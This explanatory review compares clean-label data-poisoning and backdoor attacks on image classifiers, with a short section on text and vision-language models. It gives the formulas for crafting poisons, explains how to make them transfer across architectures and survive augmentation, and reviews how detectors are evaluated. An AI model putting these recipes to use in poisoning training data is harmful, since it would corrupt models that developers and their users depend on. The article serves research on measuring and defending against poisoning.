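# How poisoning attack and defense results depend on the training setup

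## What is a clean-label poisoning attack, and how is its success measured?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model only through its training data. The attacker places altered examples where a developer will collect them, such as on a public website that a scraper visits, and the developer trains the model on them along with the rest of the data. In a clean-label poisoning attack, the altered examples have labels that look correct to a human. For example, a slightly modified picture of a frog is labeled "frog". A person checking the labels finds nothing wrong, but the trained model makes an error that the attacker chose in advance.

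Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers, and much of it uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. Published success rates range from almost zero to 100%, and much of that variation comes from how the developer trains the model.

Older attacks relied on false labels. The best known, BadNets (Gu et al., 2017), adds a small pattern to a few images and relabels them as the class the attacker wants. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) reproduced it on CIFAR-10 and needed only about 75 poisoned images out of 50,000. They also showed that the mislabelled images are easy to find. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then inspected a set containing 100 mislabelled poisons, starting with the images on which the classifier did worst. About 20 of the poisons were among the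 first 300 images. Correctly labelled poisons don't have the label errors that made these images easy to find.

### How a correctly labelled image misleads training

The earlier layers of an image classifier turn the pixels into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer draws flat boundaries between the classes in the space of those numbers. Pixel changes too small for a person to notice can move an image a long way in feature space, and the last layer receives only the features. An attacker can therefore make a picture that any human would call a frog but that sits among the airplanes in feature space. When the network trains on this picture, the boundary shifts to put it on the frog side, and a genuine airplane image close by may end up there too. Training doesn't correct this error because the airplane image is not in the training set.

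*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) measured how far a single poisoned example rotates the decision boundary of a network whose feature layers stay fixed. The average rotation was 23 degrees, and most of it happened in the first pass through the data.

The frog and the airplane are an example of a triggerless attack, in which the attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen, unmodified test image, called the target. In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants the model to misclassify any input that carries a chosen pattern, called the trigger, so the attacker must also alter the input at test time. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) point out in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that the difference in scope, one image against many, is largely a convention in the literature, since a triggerless attack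 could also aim at several targets. In both kinds of attack, the attacker makes poisons from clean base images, which usually come from the class the attacker wants the model to output by mistake, called the base class.

### Four ways to build the poisons

Most of the controlled evidence comes from attacks that construct the poison in one of four ways. In the formulas below, $f$ maps an image to its features, $b$ is a base image, and $x_p$ is the finished poison.

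Feature collision, the attack of Shafahi and colleagues, moves a base image on top of the target $t$ in feature space:

$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

The first term pulls the poison's features toward those of the target. The second keeps its pixels near the base image, and a larger $\beta$ makes the poison look more like the base image but match the target's features less closely. The attack worked best against InceptionV3, a large pre-trained network, with every layer frozen except the last. Shafahi and colleagues ran it 1,099 times on a dog-versus-fish classification task, with a different target and one poison each time. Every attack succeeded, and test accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. An earlier method by Koh and Liang had a 57% success rate on the same task.

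The attack achieved a perfect score because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images to fit, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100% success is not possible in general. In an illustrative test on a small CIFAR-10 network with all layers trainable, a single poison failed. They then used 50 poisons made from different base images, each overlaid with the target at 30% opacity, and reached about 60% success.

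An attacker often lacks the victim's own network, and two networks place the same image at different points in feature space, so a collision in one may be no collision in the other. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, therefore tried to surround the target instead of hitting it. Their convex polytope attack builds $k$ poisons on $m$ surrogate networks at once:

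$$\min_{\{x_j\},\{c_j^{(i)}\}} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|f_i(t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j^{(i)}f_i(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|f_i(t)\|^2}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j}c_j^{(i)}=1,\quad c_j^{(i)}\ge 0,\quad \|x_j-b_j\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

In words, the attack looks for poisons that change no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$ and whose features, in each surrogate, have some weighted average equal to the target's features. The weights $c$ may differ between surrogates.

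The attack relies on the fact that the region a linear classifier assigns to one class is convex, meaning that it contains everything lying between its own points. If all the poisons fall in that region and the target lies between them, the target falls in it too. Zhu and colleagues prove that the converse also holds, so no weaker condition on the features would give the same guarantee. The attack can still fail if the victim does not fit the poisons or if the target lies outside their polytope in the victim's own feature space. With five poisons in a fine-tuning set of 500 images, the attack reached success rates near or above 50% on most victims. It almost always failed when victims retrained every layer, until Zhu and colleagues imposed the same condition on the features of several layers together.

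A clean-label backdoor runs into a different obstacle. Suppose the attacker pastes a trigger onto correctly labelled birds. The network can already recognise the birds by their shape and plumage, so it has little reason to learn the trigger. Turner and colleagues tried exactly this, and even with a quarter of a class poisoned, only one of the ten classes gave a success rate above 50%. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes the same problem as a competition between the trigger and the natural content of the class. The solution of Turner and colleagues is to spoil the natural content first:

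$$x_p = T\Big(\arg\max_{\|x-b\|\le\varepsilon} L(x,y;\theta)\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, or error, of a separately trained network with weights $\theta$, $y$ is the true label, and $T$ pastes on the trigger. The attacker searches within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the base image for the version with the highest loss on this network, then adds the trigger and leaves the label unchanged. The trigger is then the easiest feature for the victim to use to fit the label. With 75 such poisons, the attack's success rate passed 50% on half the classes against victims trained from random weights. Turner and colleagues also measured the victim's loss on the poisons with the trigger removed. It stayed high throughout training, so the victim had hardly learned the birds, which supports the explanation that it relied on the trigger.

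The trigger still appears in those training images, where an inspector might see it. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept it out of the training data altogether. They took feature collision and replaced the target with $T(s)$, an image from some other class, the source class, with the trigger pasted on:

$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x)-f(T(s))\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x-b\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

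One such collision would work for only one image and one trigger position, so the full algorithm draws new source images and trigger positions at every step. It pairs each poison with a nearby triggered image in feature space and shrinks the distance between them. Saha and colleagues tested it on AlexNet, an older network, retraining only the last layer to separate two classes from ImageNet, a large photo collection. With 100 poisons added to the 800 clean training images of the base class, accuracy on triggered source images was 43.7%, compared with 98.7% for a clean model. (Their paper calls the base class the "target", a word the triggerless literature uses differently.) Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) report in *Sleeper Agent* that this attack fails on networks trained from scratch. They instead used gradient matching, which works on the training updates rather than the features.

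### What makes up a training setup

The attacker computes all these poisons on a network they have. The poisons' effect on the victim's model depends on that model's architecture and initial weights, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight updates), and the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the updates over time. It also depends on the dataset, the batch size, the length of training, any rescaling of pixel values (normalization), and any random crops and flips during training (augmentation). For example, Turner and colleagues trained a residual network as the victim for 100,000 steps, using gradient descent with momentum 0.9 and batches of 50 images. The learning rate started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold after 40,000 steps and again after 60,000.

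Then there is the question of which weights the victim trains, and from what starting point.

- In training from scratch, all weights start at random and the network learns everything from data that contain the poisons.
- In last-layer fine-tuning, the developer takes a pre-trained network and retrains only its final layer. The features stay fixed, so a poison remains where the attacker put it.
- Full fine-tuning starts from a pre-trained network too, but updates every layer, and the features can move.
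- In self-supervised pre-training, the network first learns features from unlabelled images, for example by filling in masked parts of a picture, and the developer then fits a last layer on a small labelled set. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, study attacks on this mode in which the attacker poisons the unlabelled images and the labelled set is clean.

The meaning of "end-to-end" varies between papers. Shafahi et al. and Zhu et al. use it for full fine-tuning of a pre-trained network, while Pan et al. use it for training from scratch.

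In a white-box test, the attacker builds the poisons on the victim's own network, and in a black-box test, the attacker uses a different network, called a surrogate. Zhu and colleagues add a grey-box case, where the surrogates include a network with the victim's architecture but different weights. These terms don't fit training from scratch well, because the victim's weights do not yet exist when the attacker makes the poisons. Turner and colleagues call their standard attack white-box because the attacker knows the architecture and the training procedure, but Schwarzschild and colleagues count the same attack as black-box because the surrogate and the victim have different architectures. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, also apply the terms to defenders, based on how much of the model, the data and the training process each side can see and control.

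### What the rates count

For a triggerless attack, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the victim assigns the target to the base class. Shafahi and colleagues count a trial as a failure if the target is assigned to some third class. Each trial requires making new poisons and training a victim again, so trials are few. The figure of about 60% for feature collision comes from 30 trials, which gives a standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, of about 9 percentage points. With 100 trials, it would be about 5 points.

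A backdoor is cheaper to score, because one victim can classify thousands of triggered images. Turner and colleagues define the rate as

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\big[\,h(T(x)) = y^{*} \;\big|\; y \neq y^{*}\,\big]$$

where $h$ is the trained model, $y$ the true class of the test image $x$ and $y^{*}$ the base class. The condition on the right excludes images that belong to the base class anyway. Not everyone does this. The formula in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) averages over the whole clean test set, and on CIFAR-10 that would give a trigger with no effect at all a score of nearly 10%, simply because a tenth of the test images are in the base class.

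Even under the stricter definition, a model trained with clean labels can have an ASR above zero. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), a study of backdoors planted through labels alone, includes a check on such models. They classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer, but 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats. An ASR of 6% would therefore be evidence of a backdoor for trucks and deer, but little evidence of one for dogs and cats. In their main experiments, Saha and colleagues instead report accuracy on triggered images, so a lower figure means a more successful attack. With two classes, the ASR is 100% minus this accuracy, so their 43.7% accuracy is an ASR of 56.3%. With more classes, the two figures need not add up to 100%, because a triggered image can be assigned to a wrong class that the attacker did not choose.

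Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unaltered test images. Attackers want to avoid lowering it, because a visible drop would warn the developer. Turner and colleagues found that clean accuracy was 92% with data augmentation and 87% without, with no apparent change from poisoning except when they poisoned every image of a class.

Detectors, which look for poisons in the training set, have two rates of their own:

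$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisons that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean examples that it flags. Saha and colleagues ran a detector called spectral signatures on their own poisons in ten class pairs. For each pair, it discarded 135 images from the base class, which held 800 clean images and 100 poisons. In eight pairs, all 135 were clean, giving a TPR of zero and an FPR of 17%. The detector's best result was a pair in which it discarded 55 poisons and 80 clean images.

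An attack can still succeed when the detector has a high TPR, so Pan and colleagues also delete the flagged images, train a new model on the rest, and measure its ASR and clean accuracy. If a detector catches 99% of 500 poisons in the CIFAR-10 training set with an FPR of 5%, five poisons remain and 2,475 clean images are lost. Five poisons would probably achieve little for the clean-label backdoor, which needed about 75 to exceed 50% ASR on half the classes, but feature collision against the frozen InceptionV3 needed only one. The developer has to retrain to find out how losing the clean images affects accuracy.

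The ASR after filtering can also mislead when reported alone, because a defense that ruins the classifier may bring the ASR to zero. Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025. About 65% of the papers at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported ASR, but only about 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy.

### The original experiments side by side

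Schwarzschild and colleagues recorded which conditions each paper behind the four attacks had tested. The table combines their inventory with details from those papers.

| | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim network | InceptionV3; small AlexNet variant | Eight architectures, including ResNet50 and DenseNet121 | Narrow ResNet | AlexNet and a simplified variant |
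| Data | ImageNet dogs and fish; CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet; CIFAR-10 |
| Training mode | Last layer; full fine-tuning | Last layer; full fine-tuning | From scratch | Mainly last layer |
| Optimizer | Adam | Adam | SGD with momentum | SGD |
| Normalization | No | Yes | Listed as no | Yes |
| Augmentation | No | No | Yes | No |
| Attacker's access | White-box | Grey-box and black-box | Black-box | White-box |
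| Several surrogates at once | No | Yes | No | No |
| Smallest $\varepsilon$ on CIFAR-10, in 255ths | No bound | 25.5 | 8 | 16 |
| Number of poisons | 1; about 50 | 5 | 20 to 5,000 | 100 on ImageNet pairs; 800 on CIFAR-10 |
| Headline result | 100%; about 60% | Near or above 50% on most victims | Above 50% on half the classes with 75 poisons | 43.7% accuracy on triggered ImageNet images |

The "no" under normalization for Turner and colleagues looks like a slip, because they standardized each image when they used augmentation. For their main results, they limited the overall size of the change to an image, not the change to any single pixel. For feature collision, Shafahi and colleagues enforced no pixel bound on CIFAR-10, but in the InceptionV3 experiment they repeated the attack with a bound of 2 and still reached 100% success. Schwarzschild and colleagues write at one point that the convex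 polytope paper never considered the black-box case, but their own inventory lists it, and in that paper Zhu and colleagues tested two architectures that were not among their surrogates.

No two columns agree, and the differences are large enough to reverse a ranking. Feature collision's headline success rate is 100% and the convex polytope attack's is around 50%, but the first attacker had the victim's exact feature layers and the second did not. When Zhu and colleagues ran both attacks against the same victims, feature collision never exceeded 50% and the convex polytope attack mostly did better. Schwarzschild and colleagues object that this comparison was also uneven, because one attack had a hard limit on pixel changes and the other had only a penalty.

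The choice of images differed too. Zhu and colleagues always tried to get frogs classified as ships, and Shafahi and colleagues worked largely with frogs and airplanes on CIFAR-10, so neither rate is an average over classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced one original setup for each attack, drew classes and images at random for 100 trials, and obtained success rates between 69% and 92%. Most of these rates fell steeply when they changed the setups one component at a time.

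## Does a poison built on one network work on another?

A poison built on one network usually works much less well on another, at least when the attack depends on where an image falls in one network's feature space. The main evidence comes from a 2021 study by Schwarzschild and colleagues, who rebuilt the original test of each of the four attacks and then changed one component at a time. In each of 100 trials, they chose the classes, images and network at random, picking the network from ten with the same architecture but different starting weights. The original tests used 30 trials for feature collision and 50 for convex polytope, always against the same pre-trained networks.

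The table covers the rebuilt tests, which serve as baselines, and two of the changes. One change uses a ResNet-18, a standard modern image classifier, as the victim. The other is a black-box test, in which the victim's architecture differs from the surrogate's.

| | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons built on | AlexNet variant | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | Another AlexNet variant |
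| Baseline victim | Same network | Same network | Narrow ResNet | Same network |
| Layers the victim trains | All, after pre-training | Last | All, from scratch | Last |
| Number of poisons | 50 | 5 | 500 | 800 |
| Baseline success | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Success on ResNet-18 | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Black-box success | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

The standard errors are between about 3 and 5 percentage points, so the drops are far too large to be chance, but 4% and 2% are too close to tell apart. Two cells show no change because their baselines already used the setting being tested. The convex polytope baseline had a ResNet-18 victim, and the clean-label backdoor baseline was a black-box test, with a ResNet-18 as surrogate and a narrow ResNet as victim.

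### A harder victim or a wrong surrogate

A poison may succeed less often on a new victim network because that network is harder to poison, even for an attacker who knows it, or because the poison doesn't transfer from the surrogate it was built on.

The hidden-trigger results separate the effect of a harder victim network from the effect of building the poisons on a different network. In the black-box test, the attacker built the poisons on an AlexNet and the victim was a ResNet-18, and 2% of attacks succeeded. In the ResNet-18 test, 18% succeeded. The description of that test omits the network used to build the poisons, but it was presumably a ResNet-18, because with an AlexNet the two tests would have been the same. If so, the harder victim accounts for the fall from 69% to 18%, and the mismatch between networks accounts for the fall from 18% to 2%.

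Feature collision's success rate had already dropped to 4% on ResNet-18. It had little room to fall further, so we can learn almost nothing about transfer from its 4% in the black-box test.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that ResNet-18 resists feature collision so well because it generalizes better. When the victim retrains all the layers, such a network can learn to tell the poisons from the target and still classify the target correctly. Consistent with this, without augmentation the ResNet-18 models scored 87% on clean test images and the AlexNet variant scored 74%. The switch from AlexNet to ResNet-18 also changed the pre-training optimizer from Adam to SGD, but in a separate test feature collision did no worse on AlexNets pre-trained with SGD.

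But feature collision succeeded against ResNet-18 93% of the time when Schwarzschild and colleagues froze the network's feature layers and allowed 250 poisons. The 4% result is specific to a combination of architecture and training mode.

### Why a collision doesn't carry over

Suppose the victim will give the target the poisons' label whenever the two are within some distance $\rho$ in the victim's own feature space. Write $f_v$ for the victim's features, $t$ for the target and $x_j$ for the poisons. Feature collision then needs

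$$\min_j \|f_v(x_j)-f_v(t)\| < \rho$$

The attacker can't compute this distance in a black-box attack. They can make $\|f_s(x_j)-f_s(t)\|$ small for a surrogate $s$, but that doesn't limit the distance under $f_v$. A feature vector has hundreds or thousands of entries, and a poison must match the target in all of them to collide with it. A perturbation that achieves this in the surrogate is fitted to the surrogate's weights, and a network with different weights maps the same pixels to different features.

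The convex polytope attack needs only

$$\min_{c}\Big\|\sum_j c_j f_v(x_j)-f_v(t)\Big\| < \rho, \qquad c_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j c_j=1$$

This condition is easier to meet, since it includes the first condition as the case where one poison has all the weight. Feature collision succeeds if the target falls in a small ball around a poison, and the polytope attack succeeds if it falls in or near the region between the poisons. The larger region allows for more disagreement between surrogate and victim, but not enough in the black-box test, where success fell from 88% to 16% against MobileNetV2, a small network designed for mobile devices. However, the poisons in that test came from a single surrogate architecture, and Zhu and colleagues had designed the attack for many.

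The clean-label backdoor avoids most of this difficulty because its training images contain the trigger itself, a patch of pixels that is the same whatever network the victim uses. The hidden-trigger attack relies on a collision in the surrogate's features. This difference probably explains why the hidden-trigger attack's success rate fell to 2% across architectures, while the clean-label backdoor still succeeded 86% of the time.

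### Building poisons on several networks

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's network can build the poisons on an ensemble of several surrogate networks at once. Zhu and colleagues used 18, three from each of six architectures. They also turned on dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons at each step. This varies the networks without using memory to store more of them. In the example they plotted, dropout brought the poisons closer to the attacker's goal in the victim's feature space, and it helped the convex polytope attack more than feature collision.

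Zhu and colleagues also trained the surrogates on a separate half of the data, so that they shared no training images with the victim. The poisons still transferred to victims in which only the last layer was retrained, including those whose architectures were not in the ensemble. The poisons transferred better to large networks such as DenseNet121 than to small ones such as MobileNetV2.

When victims retrained every layer, poisons that targeted only the last layer's features never succeeded on ResNet50, even though it was one of the surrogate architectures. They succeeded most often on ResNet18, which was not. Including the victim's architecture among the surrogates was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Targeting several layers at once raised the success rate above 60% on every surrogate architecture, but the poisons still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, whose structure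 differs more from the surrogates'.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested ensembles with frozen feature layers pre-trained on CIFAR-100, a 100-class dataset similar to CIFAR-10. The victim then trained a last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. Their black-box rates are averages over two architectures.

| Attack | Poisons | White-box, one surrogate | White-box, ensemble | Black-box, one surrogate | Black-box, ensemble |
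|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 | 23% | 17% | 7% | 19.5% |
| Feature collision | 100 | 59% | 40% | 5% | 33% |
| Feature collision | 250 | 93% | 79% | 17% | 69% |
| Convex polytope | 50 | 24% | 22% | 8% | 22% |
| Convex polytope | 100 | 38% | 33% | 2.5% | 28% |
| Convex polytope | 250 | 49% | 47% | 5% | 37% |

With 250 poisons, the ensemble raised feature collision's black-box success from 17% to 69% and lowered its white-box success from 93% to 79%. The drop makes sense because the attacker must now make the poisons work on several networks within the same limit on pixel changes. An attacker unsure of the victim's network would still prefer the ensemble.

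The 69% needs two qualifications. Each class had only 250 training images in this test, so 250 poisons from one base class would be every image in that class. With 50 poisons, the ensemble reached only about 20%. The test also may not have been fully black-box. The study lists three architectures pre-trained on CIFAR-100, and two of them are the black-box victims. If the ensemble came from those three, it must have included at least one victim's architecture, which would make the test partly what Zhu and colleagues call grey-box.

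Zhu and colleagues found that the convex polytope attack transferred better than feature collision when each used five poisons. In the table, however, the ensemble versions of the two attacks perform about equally with 50 poisons, and feature collision does much better with 250.

### Some surrogates transfer much better than others

In gradient matching, the attacker computes the weight update that would teach a network the desired mistake, then alters the poisons until training on them produces a similar update. In *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?*, Chen, Dutta and colleagues (2024) tested how well such poisons work on other architectures and training setups. In their main experiment, the attacker has some photographs of a particular car and wants the victim's network to misclassify other photographs of it from unknown angles. The victim trains the network from scratch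 on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and $\varepsilon$ at 16/255.

Their attack minimizes

$$D=\|\nabla L_p-\nabla L_t\|_2^2\,\big(1-\cos(\nabla L_p,\nabla L_t)\big)$$

where $\nabla L_p$ is the gradient (the direction and size of the update) from the poisons, and $\nabla L_t$ is the gradient from the known car photographs labelled as the attacker wishes. The second factor depends only on direction, and the first on size as well. An earlier attack, Witches' Brew, used direction alone.

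Even in white-box tests, the ranking of attacks changed with the network. On a small network with five convolutional layers, feature collision reached 48% and direction-only matching 30%. On ResNet-18, feature collision reached 28% and direction-only matching 82%. ResNet-18 was the easiest of four architectures to poison with direction-only matching, even though feature collision had rarely worked on it in the 2021 test, so how hard a network is to poison depends on the attack.

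Chen and colleagues ran the cross-architecture tests on three convolutional networks and LeViT-384. LeViT-384 combines convolutional layers with attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate distant parts of an image. Each row shows the network on which the attacker built the poisons.

| Surrogate | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim | LeViT-384 victim | Mean of the three other architectures |
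|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90% | 41% | 17% | 10% | 23% |
| MobileNetV2 | 61% | 82% | 31% | 16% | 36% |
| VGG11 | 80% | 74% | 84% | 61% | 72% |
| LeViT-384 | 33% | 14% | 57% | 82% | 35% |

All four surrogates gave white-box rates between 82% and 90%, so a white-box test would hardly distinguish them. But for an attacker who doesn't know the victim network, VGG11 was about three times as good a surrogate as ResNet-18. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the attacker ResNet-18 in their CIFAR-10 benchmark. If the pattern holds for other attacks, the benchmark's black-box scores are lower than an attacker with a better surrogate would achieve.

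Chen and colleagues attribute transfer to architectural similarity. They point out that VGG11 poisons worked 61% of the time on LeViT, which has four convolutional layers, and 41% of the time on a version of the Swin transformer, which has one. Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because transfer between the same two networks depends on the direction. VGG11 poisons worked on ResNet-18 80% of the time, but ResNet-18 poisons worked on VGG11 17% of the time. Chen and colleagues also note that VGG11 lacks residual connections, the shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, but they did not test this feature's effect in isolation.

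These rates come from ten combinations of car and intended class, with eight victims trained for each. Ten is a small sample because success varies widely between targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran direction-only gradient matching on ResNet-18 for 900 pairs of airplane image and intended class. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the pairs succeeded in all eight runs and 17% in fewer than 40% of them. With a similar spread, an average over ten combinations would have a standard error of roughly ten points. The gap between 80% and 17% is too large for that error to explain. The gap between LeViT and Swin is less certain, though using the same targets on both networks would make that comparison more reliable.

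The same poisons also depended on the attacker and victim using similar training setups. On ResNet-18, the attack succeeded 90% of the time when both used random flips and crops, but only 34% of the time when the attacker used them and the victim didn't. The rate was 79% when neither used them, so for this attack most of the drop came from the mismatch rather than from the victim training without flips and crops.

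### Transformers and newer attacks

Results from 2025 and 2026 show that some clean-label backdoors now transfer between architectures with little loss of effectiveness. In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2025) tested one on three vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them mainly with attention. The attacker first uses a surrogate model to optimize a faint pattern that moves images from all classes close together in feature space. The attacker then adds the pattern to a few correctly labelled training images. The poison rate was 0.01%, or five images on CIFAR-10.

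When the surrogate had the victim's architecture, the clean-label version succeeded in 94% to 100% of cases across the three transformers and three datasets, with an average of 98.5%. With a ResNet-34 surrogate, it succeeded in 90% to 98% of cases (average 93.4%), and when the attacker also lacked the victim's data, in 87% to 98% (average 91.7%). For convolutional victims, a surrogate with a different architecture did not lower the average success rate. This attack therefore still depends on the surrogate's architecture, losing about five points on average when a convolutional surrogate is used against a transformer.

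Because these rates are so close to 100%, a fainter pattern might show a larger difference. The result also doesn't apply to triggerless attacks. Feng and colleagues put the same pattern in the training images and the test images, as in the clean-label backdoor that still worked in the 2021 black-box test. A triggerless attacker can't change the test image. For that kind of attack, the comparable transformer results are from Chen and colleagues, and range from 10% to 61% on LeViT with a convolutional surrogate.

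In text classification, the surrogate's network family can affect an attack's success even when the attacker uses the surrogate only to choose which training texts will carry the trigger. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), choices made with BERT, RoBERTa or DistilBERT, three related transformers, worked well on all three. Choices made with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, generally gave lower success on transformers, most clearly on IMDB film reviews.

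Poisons can also be made without a surrogate classifier. *CBV* (2026) uses diffusion models, which generate images, to make clean-label poisons for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. It succeeded more often than earlier clean-label methods on all four models tested. On those models, one of the earlier methods scored between 7% and 14% on question answering.

Some recent work on triggerless attacks omits the black-box case. Xu and colleagues tested only attackers who know the architecture and the training scheme, because they wanted to measure the strongest threat and because attacks through surrogates "suffer a severe performance drop". Their evidence for the drop is the 2021 study by Schwarzschild and colleagues, which predates the VGG11 results. Xu and colleagues' 79% on ResNet-18 is therefore a white-box rate, and Chen and colleagues' table shows that such a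 rate is a poor predictor of results on other victims.

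## How do augmentation, optimizer and learning-rate schedule change an attack's success?

Most developers flip and crop their training images at random because this makes the network more accurate. In the 2021 tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, it also cut the success of all four attacks, in one case from 86% to 1%. The researchers ran baseline tests without augmentation, then added flips, crops and normalization. For the two triggerless attacks, they tried both the SGD optimizer, which applies one learning rate to all weights, and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

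| | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Normalization and augmentation, Adam | 42% | 37% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Normalization and augmentation, SGD | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |

In their text, Schwarzschild and colleagues give 19.09% for the convex polytope attack with SGD, where their table has 12%. The table is more credible, because 100 trials can only produce whole percentages. (A rate of 19.09% would fit 21 successes in 110 trials.)

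The paper concludes that networks trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison, but its results support this only for the convex polytope attack. Feature collision's success rate was nine percentage points higher with SGD than with Adam, though this difference could be chance, since each rate has a standard error of about five points.

Switching the optimizer also changed the learning rate. For feature collision's AlexNet variant, the Adam runs started at 0.001 and halved the rate every 32 epochs (passes through the data), while the SGD runs started at 0.01 and divided the rate by 10 after epochs 100 and 150. For the convex polytope attack, it is unclear whether the baseline used Adam, because the study's list of CIFAR-10 models includes no ResNet-18 trained with Adam. If the baseline already used SGD, augmentation alone lowered the attack's success rate from 88% to 12%.

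The hidden-trigger attack gives the clearest evidence about augmentation alone. Its baseline already used normalization and SGD, and the schedule stayed the same, so adding augmentation caused the drop in success from 69% to 11%.

### Why flips and crops can break a poison

An attacker computes a perturbation for one exact arrangement of pixels. If the victim crops or flips the image, the network trains on a shifted or mirrored copy, and the many tiny pixel changes that together moved the original far in feature space may no longer have that combined effect. The network can still recognise the object in the image, such as a frog, because it learns to do so in any position.

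Augmentation can make a patch-based backdoor fail because the patch in the training images may no longer match the one used at test time. In the 2021 tests, the clean-label backdoor used a 3×3 patch in the bottom right corner. A flip moves that patch to the bottom left and a crop can remove it, but the attacker still puts it in the bottom right at test time.

This can't fully explain the results for the other three attacks, because Schwarzschild and colleagues describe adding augmentation to pre-training, before the victim trains on any poison. The cause is presumably the network itself. Augmentation raised the AlexNet variant's test accuracy from 74% to 82% with Adam and 86% with SGD, and Zhu and colleagues had already suggested that networks that generalize better are harder to poison.

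An attacker who expects augmentation can prepare for it. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, did so for gradient matching. Write $\mathcal{B}$ for the mismatch between the weight update from the poisons and the one the attacker wants, $\delta_i$ for the change to base image $x_i$, and $a_i$ for a random augmentation. The attacker then solves

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[\mathcal{B}\big(a_1(x_1+\delta_1),\dots,a_P(x_P+\delta_P)\big)\Big]$$

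At each of 250 steps, the algorithm samples a shift, a crop and possibly a flip for every poison, and computes the mismatch on the transformed images. It then traces the gradient back through the transformation to the original pixels, which is possible because each transformed pixel is a weighted average of original pixels. Over many steps, changes that help in only one position tend to cancel out, leaving those that help in most positions.

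Geiping and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned and $\varepsilon$ at 16/255. When neither side used augmentation, the attack succeeded every time. When only the victim used it, success fell to 32.5%, and when the attacker optimized through it as well, success recovered to 91.25%. The standard errors are 12 and 6 points because there were only ten targets, but the recovery is much larger than that. Building the poisons on eight networks without augmentation gave 78.75%. (The table lists the victim in this last test as training without augmentation, which is probably a slip, since the caption presents the ensemble as an alternative to optimizing through augmentation.)

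Because flips and crops are common, 91.25% is a better guide to the threat than 32.5%. But the attacker has to guess the victim's augmentation correctly, since Chen and colleagues found a similar drop in success when the mismatch was reversed.

Geiping and colleagues also ran MetaPoison, an earlier attack that simulates a few of the victim's training steps and builds its poisons on 24 networks. Against ResNet-18 victims trained with augmentation, SGD and learning-rate drops, MetaPoison succeeded 42.5% of the time, compared with 90% for gradient matching. Because every victim in this comparison was trained with augmentation, it doesn't show how much augmentation reduced MetaPoison's success rate.

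### Mixing images together

Some developers use stronger augmentations that combine two training images. Mixup averages both the pixels and the labels:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and splits the label according to the area each image covers. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova et al., 2020) reports that CutMix and mixup both greatly weaken triggerless and backdoor attacks, including poisoning attacks adapted to the defense. In the backdoor tests, CutMix also raised validation accuracy by 9%.

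*DP-InstaHide* (2021) reports results for an attack that adds a simple patch to training images of the class the attacker wants the model to output. In the most aggressive setting, CutMix lowered the attack's success from 98.3% to 14.1%. Mixup made the attack less successful when only some images of the class had the patch, but not when all of them did.

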